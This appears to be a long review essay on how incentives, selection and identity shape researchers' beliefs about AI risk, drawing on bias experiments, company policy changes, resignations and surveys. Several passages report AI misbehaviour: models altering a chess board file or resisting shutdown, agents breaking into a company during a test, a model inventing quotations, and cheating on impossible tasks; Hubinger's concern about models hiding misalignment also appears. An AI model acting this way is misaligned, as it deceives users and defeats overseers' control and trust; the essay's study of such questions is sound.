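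In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), the 26 pairs who bargained in the usual way differed by $21,783 in their guesses of the judge's award, about 70% of the award itself, even though good guesses earned them money or points towards a grade. Of these pairs, 35% never settled.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. They found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the fall in settlements.

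*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that law students' predictions about a case favored the side they had been assigned to argue. In mock Supreme Court hearings on an insider-trading case, 391 students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as the judge. Afterwards, 50% of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the defendant's advocates. Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less, and those who had known it for five days were about equally biased.

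Because roles were assigned at random, a systematic difference between the groups' predictions means that at least one group must be wrong, so we can detect the bias without knowing who should have won. This is useful for alignment, where nobody knows the right answer either. Practising lawyers' predictions also lean towards their own clients, but lawyers choose which side to work for, as Spamann points out, and employees of AI companies likewise choose their employers.

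Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because other experiments found that the bias continues after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to want that side to win. The students may have built a coherent case and then been unable to take it apart. He also notes that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

### Auditors and their clients

Auditors are in a position closer to the company researcher's, because the company whose accounts they check pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American firms. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a difference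 of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

A real client might have more influence, because the clients in the study were imaginary and the auditors had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards whoever had hired them, but that result is hard to interpret because the paper reports it as non-significant, with a p-value of 0.081, while the F statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046.

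A second experiment tested whether money was responsible. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers to play buyers and sellers of a fictional company, or agents who advised them. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenter what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value given by a panel of experts. The sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Most agents knew their role might have affected their judgment, but they greatly underestimated the effect. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' value.

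Some of these agents earned more if their client did well, some could hope for further business, and some received a flat $9. Their private valuations didn't differ significantly by type of pay. In a third experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the valuations still differed, at $16.5 million versus $11.3 million. Agents who had got to know their clients did not differ significantly from those who never met them.

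The second experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few dollars are also a poor stand-in for shares in an AI company. Still, the results suggest that giving up her shares wouldn't make the company researcher neutral, and that an unpaid volunteer for a campaign against her company could be biased too. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their theory of why professionals often don't realise how much a conflict of interest has compromised them "moral seduction".

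### Who paid for the trial

Peer review and good methods might remove these biases before publication. Medicine has the best evidence on whether they do. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared studies of drugs or medical devices by who sponsored them.

Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their results.

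The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry-sponsored studies have a bias that these checks can't detect. But companies choose what to test, and if they test the products most likely to work, they will get more favorable results even without bias. Nobody assigns sponsors to drugs at random, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The result of an AI company's safety evaluation could likewise come from the company's choice of tests, even if the evaluation passed every check of its methods.

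Small adjustments to estimates are hard for reviewers to catch. One analyst, cited in a debate among effective altruists about motivated reasoning, admitted to slightly skewing each estimate, and peer review caught none of it. One person's admission doesn't show how common such skewing is. If an analysis multiplies eight estimates and each is 10% too favourable, the result is more than twice what it should be (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though a reviewer could defend each one.

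### Convenient beliefs at AI companies

Three beliefs would suit almost any AI developer because they allow it to keep building, though all three could be true. The first is that serious problems will show up early, in models weak enough to fix. The second is that methods that work on current models will also work on much more capable ones. The third is that a careful developer should stay at the frontier, because otherwise careless ones will lead.

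If people at AI companies hold these beliefs more often than outsiders, the companies' interests may have shaped what they think. Employees may also know more, because they see models and test results that outsiders don't, or they may honestly disagree about evidence that everyone has. Or the companies may attract people who already thought this way. Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers, half of them optimists. If 30% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists join AI companies, the companies will employ 150 optimists and 50 pessimists. Optimists will make up 75% of the companies' researchers and 44% of those elsewhere, though nobody has changed their mind.

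The case that best fits the incentive explanation is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

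The pledge put little burden on the company while dangerous models seemed far away. Once pausing meant falling behind, the company decided that a careful developer shouldn't have to pause alone. But someone could honestly argue for the change, because if competitors carry on, a lone pause may barely delay dangerous models and may leave the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic may have learned since making the pledge that others wouldn't follow its example. Some of its leaders may always have thought a lone pause pointless, or the employees who would have objected may have left. The company could even have changed its policy without anyone there changing their beliefs about alignment.

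Anyone who sincerely accepts the argument about competitors should want them all to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for roughly that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it whether or not others did the same. This counts against the idea that Anthropic will believe whatever lets it build fastest. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a leading company loses less from a slowdown that applies to everyone than from pausing alone.

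### Employees who disagree

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is evidence against a simple version of the incentive explanation, in which employees can't believe anything inconvenient. He adapted it in November 2025 from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic a month earlier. He doesn't seem to have been defying his employer, since the 19 people he thanks for their comments include Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders.

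The essay challenges the first convenient belief, that serious problems show up early. Hubinger thinks the problems found so far are the easy kind, because the models wrote out their misaligned reasoning and misbehaved openly in staged tests. He expects harder ones partly because a model trained to predict text can play many characters. A weak model is bad at playing a superintelligent AI, so training favours simpler characters, such as AIs from fiction. As models become more capable, training may begin to favour the superintelligent character, which could be much better at hiding any misalignment. At the start of 2024, he gave a 10–15% chance that training would accidentally select misaligned characters with catastrophic results.

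Leike's doubts about applying current methods to models that people can't understand go against the second belief. In *Alignment is not solved*, he also reports that Anthropic researchers spent a good part of 2025 on supervising AI at hard tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress and don't really know why.

These views are partly convenient for Hubinger and his employer. His stress-testing team's work matters more if alignment is hard. He also thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", and says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want after ideal reflection, he would probably choose Claude. The next steps he lists are all research that a company with capable models is well placed to do, and they don't include slowing down. An essay about research priorities doesn't have to discuss slowing down, but leaving it out means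 the essay doesn't address the third convenient belief.

The other explanations fit Hubinger's case too. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried about alignment, which would make worried employees less surprising. He may know things about its models that outsiders don't. He and his more optimistic colleagues could also see the same results and honestly disagree. One critic, for example, shared much of his essay's concern but objected to his confidence that people would succeed if alignment turned out to be easy, and thought they would fail even then unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously.

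Two resignations in 2026 provide a different kind of evidence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested, so his statement went against his financial interest. David Robinson then left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen its safety reports on 12 major launches and led the writing of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

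Robinson's objections were mostly practical. He said he had never, as far as he knew, worked with anyone at the company who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted the company to plan as carefully as those industries do. He also rejected the second convenient belief. He said alignment was a scientific problem that nobody knew how to solve, and that more effort and resources wouldn't be enough.

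Both men may have known more than outsiders, and both may have disagreed with their colleagues for years. Leaving can bring rewards as well as losses. New York Magazine, for example, ran a cover feature with interviews of people who had quit AI companies. Robinson also thought the need for outside experts was new, because models had become much more dangerous in six months. That may be true, but it is also a comfortable belief for someone who oversaw safety reports under the old system. A critic answered that the company had needed outside experts all along.

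Colleagues and former colleagues reacted to the same resignation quite differently, so working for the same company evidently doesn't make everyone believe the same thing. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, thought Robinson's main criticism was correct and said he had no preconceived views about extinction. Miles Brundage, who used to work there, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step to learn from their use and relies on the belief that problems show up early. He thought it had become an excuse to release products with known flaws. Another OpenAI employee replied that iterative deployment had been a great success, and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, people would know it because of that approach.

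Resignations are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks, because satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. Resignations also change who is left. If 25 of the 50 pessimists in the example above resigned, the share of optimists on the companies' staff would rise from 75% to 86%. Outsiders might suspect that the companies had pressured employees to be optimistic, or that employees had fallen into the shared denial that Bénabou describes, when the share had risen only because some pessimists had left.

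### Reasons to sound the alarm

Safety groups and advocates face the opposite incentive. Good news about alignment could lead donors and journalists to lose interest in non-profit researchers' work. These researchers may have far less money at stake than an executive with shares in an AI company, but the auditor experiments suggest that smaller stakes wouldn't prevent bias, because participants paid a flat fee were biased too.

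In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor argued that people were exaggerating how soon human-level AI would arrive, partly because near dates attract funding. One of her examples was an organisation that expected such AI within 20 years but kept much of its reasoning secret, citing safety, so outsiders couldn't check it. She was criticising predictions about timing rather than alignment theories, but short timelines make alignment seem more urgent, which helps the groups working on it.

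One reply is that the incentives don't all favour short timelines. An academic who predicted human-level AI within a few years could look foolish, and a company that wants to avoid regulation would prefer people to think the danger is remote. Another reply is that a claim can be true even if it is profitable to make. AI has advanced so much since 2019 that short timelines now seem much less outlandish, though that doesn't explain why people believed in them at the time. Taylor's point about secrecy is harder to answer, and it also applies to developers who say that confidential test results make them confident.

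Researchers who try to demonstrate misalignment have an incentive to find it. Much of this work uses model organisms, which are models or test environments built to make misalignment easy to study. Transformer notes that many early demonstrations of misalignment came from such research. Hubinger says he wants it to produce evidence that the hard problems are real, which he thinks is important for persuading the rest of the world to invest in solving them. That aim is reasonable if the problems are real, but it also means that a researcher who finds no misalignment has less to show for her work.

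Palisade Research, a non-profit, published experiments in which AI models cheated at chess by altering the file that recorded the board, or resisted being shut down. A critic said that you could roughly guess the results of motivated research like this from the researchers' general views. A member of the group replied that expecting a result isn't the same as deciding it in advance. Scientists who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer, the member argued, wanted to prove it because they thought it was true and important, but good ones would still have reported negative results.

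He added that he and his colleagues didn't think current models posed a danger of escaping human control, and that Palisade published its transcripts and code. He had expected some models to alter the board file if they couldn't win otherwise. But he couldn't predict which ones would, and some used methods he hadn't thought of, such as trying to replace their opponent. This is fairly good evidence that the group hadn't arranged its results. A group that only wanted to frighten people would also have little reason to say that current models weren't dangerous.

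Publishing the transcripts doesn't fully answer the critic, because the drug trials mostly passed checks of their methods as well. Readers also need to know how many set-ups the researchers tried. Suppose a model misbehaves in only 1% of possible set-ups. A group that tries 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one where it misbehaves (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The demonstration would prove that the behaviour is possible, but a reader who didn't know about the other attempts would think it much more common than it is. A developer that reports only the tests its model passed misleads people in the same way.

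Funders can strengthen or weaken the incentive towards alarm. An employee of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, wrote that every AI-related project they examined seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good, so they mostly ended up supporting research and training. A critic of motivated reasoning among effective altruists thought this funder probably judged projects better than most organisations did, because its staff had less pride at stake in any one project. The critic believed that organisations' internal estimates of their own work were rarely negative.

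Just as companies may select for optimism, safety groups can select for pessimism, even if no member changes their mind for money. If members treat a newcomer's optimism as naive, optimistic people will leave or keep quiet. The members will then notice that everyone they consider sensible agrees with them.

### What would separate incentive from selection

Surveys that compare the beliefs of AI company employees with those of other people can't separate these explanations, however many people answer. It would help to know what people believed before they took the job, what they learned there, and what they would have believed if they had worked somewhere else.

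| What to measure | If incentives change beliefs | If organisations attract like-minded people | If staff have better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences before applying and a year after joining | The gap between staff and outsiders grows | The gap is there from the start | The gap grows |
| Credences after outsiders see the confidential evidence | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap narrows |
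| Judgments of one safety report by people randomly told who hired them | Judgments differ by employer | No difference | No difference |
| Credences before and after shares vest on a fixed date | Credences may shift | No shift | No shift |

The first comparison should include people who turned down an offer or narrowly missed one, since their beliefs best indicate what the new employees would have believed without the job. It should also include people who join safety groups. Following people after they leave would help less than expected because, if Spamann's explanation is right, a bias that began with the job could continue long after it ended. The vesting test has a similar weakness, because Moore and colleagues found bias in people who had nothing to gain from their client's success.

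The third comparison would be the easiest to run. Researchers could give alignment specialists the same ambiguous safety report, tell half that the developer had hired them and half that a safety charity had, and ask both groups how likely the model was to be safe. If the effect were as large as it was for the auditors, they would need about 115 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting that many specialists would be hard in such a small field. The study by Chen and colleagues recruited only 28 alignment researchers.

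An experiment like that would measure the effect of an hour in an imaginary job, but fellowship programmes could study real jobs. When a developer and a safety group would both accept the same fellow, and the fellow had no strong preference, the programme could assign the placement by coin toss and ask for the fellow's credences at the start and again a year later.

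## Personal testimony on doom and hope as identity

A fellow whose placement was decided by coin toss would soon have ties to her employer beyond her salary. She would make friends at work, defend her employer's plans to outsiders, and perhaps come to think of herself as the sort of person who works there. Any of these could make a theory of alignment harder to give up. The evidence on this comes mostly from what people have written about themselves or accused each other of, so it is detailed but includes almost no measurements.

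### What a change of mind would cost

Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes identity-protective reasoning as a tendency to credit or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits the beliefs that predominate in one's group. He doesn't find this strange, and The Dish's *Why We Disregard Uncomfortable Facts* (2014) quotes his argument that nothing an ordinary person believes about global warming will change the danger it poses to her, whereas the wrong belief could make people she depends on think less of her. The man at the non-profit is in a similar position, since he would have to explain any change of mind to his donors, his colleagues and most of his friends.

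Researchers disagree about how aware people are of keeping to their group's line. According to the review *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, Kahan and his colleagues proposed that people often do this deliberately to avoid exclusion or reprisals. Those people could admit it years later, but personal testimony will leave out anyone who never noticed doing it.

*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* adds to the doubts about Kahan's idea that skilled reasoners are the most polarised. In its American data, more conservative people held more misperceptions about the virus (a coefficient of 0.47), and better reasoners held fewer (−0.29). If Kahan were right, the gap in misperceptions between liberals and conservatives should have been wider among better reasoners, but reasoning skill barely changed it (−0.01). The gap in perceived risk from the virus widened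 only slightly with reasoning skill (−0.06). Scientific training may not protect people from the influence of identity. The Cultural Cognition Project points to decades of research on how scientists' affiliations and social identities shape what they observe.

### From a number to a label

In *Varieties of Doom*, the writer recalls sometimes giving people in private a "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, of 12%. The writer thought "doom" was a vague word that lumped several outcomes together. At some point, people decided that any figure over 10% made someone a "doomer", which the writer thought was wrong.

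Moving from 9% to 12% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, slightly weaker than the audit that moved the company researcher from 40% to 50%. The change of opinion is small, but it puts a person in a different camp. Someone who likes her present camp has a reason to stop at 9%, and she has another if she has announced her figure in public, because other people will remember it.

Each camp admires different qualities, and pessimists get credit for foresight. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a former sceptic admits they thought AI was a "nothingburger" and now says the AI safety community was right about its progress. The community earned that credit by predicting how fast AI would advance, not by predicting that alignment will fail, but a pessimist known for both predictions may not want to give up either. Worry can also become a contest. One person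 with friends in these circles described them proclaiming the end of the world with every new model, each trying to seem more worried, and therefore cleverer, than the others.

Optimists admire people who build things and stay cheerful. In *2023*, a 2026 essay on AI, Dean Ball calls techno-optimism "not a point of view so much as it is a duty". He thinks people owe this optimism to the ancestors who toiled for them and to future generations.

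The two camps may have similar career interests. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the critics who wrote *The AI Con*, as saying that nearly all doomers consider AI development good on balance and that many have built their careers on it. If so, their careers depend on AI being enormously important, whether it saves people or kills them. Both camps would then have the most to lose by accepting that AI will turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology.

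### The accusation of addiction

In 2022 a writer called Valentine argued on an online forum popular with alignment researchers that many of them were caught in something like an addiction. On his account, they think hard about the end of the world to distract themselves from some pain, unconnected with AI, that they can't bear to feel. The pain is still there afterwards, so they need the distraction again, and the body's fight-or-flight response makes it all seem urgent. Valentine allowed that the arguments for AI being dangerous might be perfectly correct, but he thought people were also using them to avoid this pain. As a test, he suggested that people aren't perceiving reality accurately if their bodies are in a state of emergency over something that no action in the next few minutes can affect.

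He had been through it himself. Around 2015 and 2016 everything felt epic to him, and even how to deal with the garbage at a workshop seemed to bear on humanity's survival. It was often thrilling, and he couldn't stop until he broke down.

Some readers recognised themselves in Valentine's description. One had used AI strategy as an escape and had been afraid to stop, because much of their security in social life depended on being the sort of person who did it. Another had lived much as he described and would have been grateful for his advice at the time, but still thought that AI might kill everyone. That counts somewhat against the idea that fear was sustaining the belief, since the belief remained after the habit had gone. It isn't conclusive, because a bias can outlast its cause, as Spamann's law students suggest. Other readers had never felt any panic and still expected AI to wipe out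 humanity. One of them would have much preferred a future of building new things and was disappointed not to expect one.

Critics objected that the same argument would work against anyone who cares about anything, including a baseball fan. Valentine had also said that the need to have the real danger addressed came from the addiction. But if objecting to a diagnosis confirms it as much as agreeing does, neither is evidence for it. A counterexample to his test is someone locked in a room without water, with a five-digit combination lock on the door. Trying one code a second, she could need almost 28 hours to get out, so she should start soon even though no particular minute matters. Another reader answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help her do it. This is a fair defence of Valentine's advice to calm down, but not of his diagnosis.

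Pessimists also face the opposite accusation, that they feel too little. *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) claims that none of the AI doomers have changed how they live, and compares them with believers who expect heaven but don't look forward to death. This is false, since Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested. One person who had talked to hundreds of people as they began to take the idea of superhuman AI seriously thought it often disrupted their lives more than losing a childhood religion. Some agonised over whether they could still justify buying a hot cocoa. Believing that catastrophe is a serious possibility may also leave much of a person's life unchanged. Someone who gives it a 30% chance should still pay into a pension, because she has a 70% chance of needing it.

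The two accusations don't fit together well. If panic shows that a pessimist is addicted to pessimism and calm shows that the pessimist is posing, no pessimist could count as sincere.

### The comparison with religion

People have often expected the end of the world. An essay from the Social Science Research Council discusses fears about AI alongside a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, a writer who had become less worried cited this history as one reason and added that people see problems but not solutions. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that climate scientists deserve more trust because predictions about AI resemble Christian predictions of the apocalypse and climate predictions don't.

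Someone who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that environmentalism has strong apocalyptic tendencies of its own. The response was that climate predictions had come true. This is a good answer, but it abandons the original argument because it relies on the predictions' record rather than on what they resemble.

People evidently predict the end of the world when it isn't coming, as the list of failed dates shows, so the bare fact that someone predicts it deserves little weight. The failed dates are much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction to the list. They also don't help a listener who can examine the pessimist's reasons. A reply to *The AI Messiah*, an essay that makes the comparison with religion, went further and argued that if people had to distrust their own reasoning whenever others with superficially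 similar beliefs disagreed, they would have to accept a one-in-three chance that they were asleep.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction of extinction with parables and offer no theory that data could refute. This complaint bears on identity because people can build their lives around a belief that nothing can refute without risking having to give it up. The founders have a business interest in making the complaint, but readers can check it against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It doesn't apply to every pessimist. Hubinger, for example, lowered one of his estimates when models grew and the problem he had feared didn't appear.

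### Nobody wants to expect extinction

The obvious objection is that pessimism is miserable, and the people it hurts plainly don't believe in doom for comfort. When Yudkowsky suggested that people should aim to help humanity die with dignity, one reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on living with it. The same reader guessed, without any data, that the subject was hurting 10–40% of AI researchers quite badly.

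But a person can value a role and still dread the subject it deals with, as the man at the non-profit may. Valentine remembered feeling terror and excitement together. One of his readers said the "doom game" was fun and made them more motivated and self-confident, since nothing worse could happen.

People can also feel dread without seeing themselves in a role. Another reader had been terrified from the age of five by death and the eventual end of the universe. They had worked it out alone, the few adults they told couldn't help, and none of it felt epic. So we can't tell from a pessimist's distress whether the role matters to them, but their response to good news might be better evidence. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), a member of the AI safety community who had grown more pessimistic set out to list reasons for optimism, and concluded that the answer was no. Someone who only wanted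 to be the one who saw disaster coming would have had little reason to write it.

### The accusation of denial

Optimists have left fewer personal accounts than pessimists, perhaps because hope rarely makes people ill. Their critics accuse them of denying the danger because they can't bear to face it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, attributes this accusation to six speakers. It attributes to one speaker the opposing accusation that men warn of extinction because AI threatens their status.

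Ball's essay gives the critics a more specific argument. If optimism is a duty to the dead, a person who concludes that a technology should be stopped has failed them, and evidence doesn't change that duty. A company researcher who felt this way would be ashamed to tell her managers to halt a project, regardless of how halting it affected the value of her shares.

Ball does give reasons. He expects machines more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but doubts that intelligence alone would let them take over the world. He argues that nobody could look at a dry planet about to get rain and work out exactly where its rivers would run in 50 years. He also argues that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, wouldn't invent all of modern science, because most knowledge comes from slow and expensive experiments. Some knowledge exists only inside organisations such as the chipmaker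 TSMC, where no single employee knows it all.

He also says he would change his mind and support a ban on developing AI if he thought an AI could go from today's knowledge to full molecular engineering almost overnight. He criticises the "anti-doom" crowd for dismissing every risk that seems exotic, and he expects some potentially catastrophic misuse of AI. He doesn't behave like someone who refuses to consider the risks. But his argument overlooks that an AI wouldn't need to predict everything or seize anything if people willingly handed it power.

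Other optimists argue that the public sees a distorted picture. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) thinks "the case for optimism is being undersold". He wrote after OpenAI agents alarmed many people by breaking into the company Hugging Face during a test. He compares the more worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, which would destroy many dummies without showing that cars are inherently unsafe. The comparison suits experiments in which developers remove the safeguards and nobody outside gets hurt, but it suits the Hugging Face incident less well because the agents attacked a real company.

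The more cautious essays of 2026 are harder to explain as denial. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a writer sympathetic to the sceptics finds the casual optimists' arguments poor but still thinks recent progress justifies some optimism. The writer also says that most of their trust in current models comes from the models' inability to seize power.

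### People who changed their minds

In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer admits, "I find it hard not to twist the facts or my opinions" to fit a gut feeling. This admission is good evidence that the pull exists and of what it is like. It doesn't show how far the writer's credence moved, and people are bad at guessing this, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were. Ana, whose wish multiplied her odds by 4, could describe her career in full without knowing how large that effect was.

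Changes of mind are a partial check, because they show what someone was prepared to give up. They are also a biased sample. Some people change their minds without writing about it, and those who do write essays may be welcomed by their new side.

Garriga-Alonso worked on AI safety, but came to argue in *Alignment will happen by default* that his field's main problem was largely resolving on its own. One of his examples was an experiment in which an AI trader could profit from inside information. Instructions that strongly discouraged insider trading cut it to nearly 0%, and instructions that strongly encouraged it raised it to nearly 100%, which suggested to him that the model was trying to do what people wanted. He warned that people working on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger. Changing his mind removed the justification for his own work, but it also freed him to turn to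 causes such as animal suffering.

His responses to objections also don't look like attempts to protect a new identity. One reader complained that a model had presented invented quotations from a document as real. Garriga-Alonso tried the same request, found that the model had again supplied a quotation without reading the document, and called this "a bit of an update". Another reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even when the instructions asked it to report the problem. Garriga-Alonso later added a note calling his remarks on insider trading naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

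*The Education of a Doomer* (2026) is a programmer's account of moving in the opposite direction, from hope to pessimism. Born in 1994, he grew up on science fiction and found the real future dull until AI made the future he had dreamt of seem close. He had hoped that alignment would be a normal engineering problem. By September 2026 he thought that training by reward was making models increasingly misaligned, and that people would hand control to them anyway. Wishful thinking can't easily explain the change, because he had wanted the opposite to be true.

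Other motives may have influenced his view. Much of his evidence is about things he resents, such as machine-written articles and the decline of serious talk about programming, and disliking what AI has done to his profession could make bad news about AI more believable to him. He also published on 8 September, the same day as Hanania, who noted that doomerism was becoming more popular. Joining the pessimists was probably easier that month than it had been a year before. His claim that serious incidents are becoming more common is compatible with Windows on Theory's report that models are better aligned. If each task is half as likely to go wrong but people give models ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents.

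*(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (Smith, 2026) describes a change of outlook that began with a wish to be more cheerful. Writing a book about AI and human extinction had left Richard Smith "depressed as hell" in December, and before Christmas he vowed to lighten up and stop being a burden to his friends and family. He relapsed at his brother's birthday party, where he ranted about the end of days until a couple he didn't know left for the buffet. By March he was somewhat more optimistic. The change brought him relief and made his company easier, though it may have slightly weakened the case for his book. Wishful thinking would produce this order of events, but so would recovery from a depression that had made him too gloomy about the evidence.

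Yudkowsky's reversal is the oldest and best known. According to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, he wanted to hasten superintelligent AI until he studied the problem more closely, and then began warning about it. Identity is a poor explanation for this change, because he gave up a plan he cared about and had hardly any pessimist movement to join, being one of its founders. But it could help explain why he has kept his view in the two decades since, during which he has gained followers and a subculture that he founded.

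He also kept much of his old view. He still thinks superintelligence is desirable in principle, because people will need it to settle other solar systems, and he still works on what he considers the most important problem. He now puts the chance that building it would kill everyone at 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1. He would need about thirteen independent audits, each as encouraging as the company researcher's, to think survival was as likely as not.

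## Surveys, debate transcripts and forecasting records

Yudkowsky's figure is near one end of a very wide range. At the other end, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of a catastrophe at effectively zero. Experts could disagree this much because of what they stand to gain, how they see themselves or what they know. They may also have chosen jobs that suited opinions they already held. A survey mostly shows the conclusions people reached, so inferring any of these causes from the answers takes some care.

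### Knowledge and concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The published figures imply that only seven or eight respondents were safety researchers and 14 worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where he did the study.

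Respondents rated nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The correlations were loose, and many people held a mixture of views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

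Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the results.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another term was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew about it, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

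Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is an alternative explanation to motivated reasoning, because someone who has never met an argument can't have rejected it for being unwelcome. Both can also contribute, since people's wishes affect what they read.

But the evidence for the familiarity explanation is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the few safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did (the standard deviation was 1.3), the differences between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if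 knowing the term made no difference to opinions within either group.

Worry could also lead to knowledge, because worried people have more reason to read about the risk. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, so at least 14% expected this while hardly knowing the term. An optimist could even attribute concern to a lack of knowledge, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

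Field tested the effect of arguments more directly by randomly giving each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. People's views barely moved whichever one they read. Field thinks they may have been defensive or found it hard to change their minds. But only about 22 people finished each reading, and some may have already known the argument or found it weak. One gave a specific reason for objecting, which was that the text naively extrapolated from a graph.

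The survey's closest measure of respondents' wishes is its question about when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would prudence, because someone who believes we can always turn off a misbehaving AI has less reason to wait.

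If financial interest explained people's views, respondents in industry should have been the most dismissive of the risk, but their answers were mixed. They were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but less inclined to say that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Even safety researchers agreed with the second statement a little more than industry respondents did (2.14). Only 14 respondents were from industry, so these gaps are weak evidence.

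### Company staff and outsiders

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) had more participants from the leading AI companies. It is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former employees of these companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

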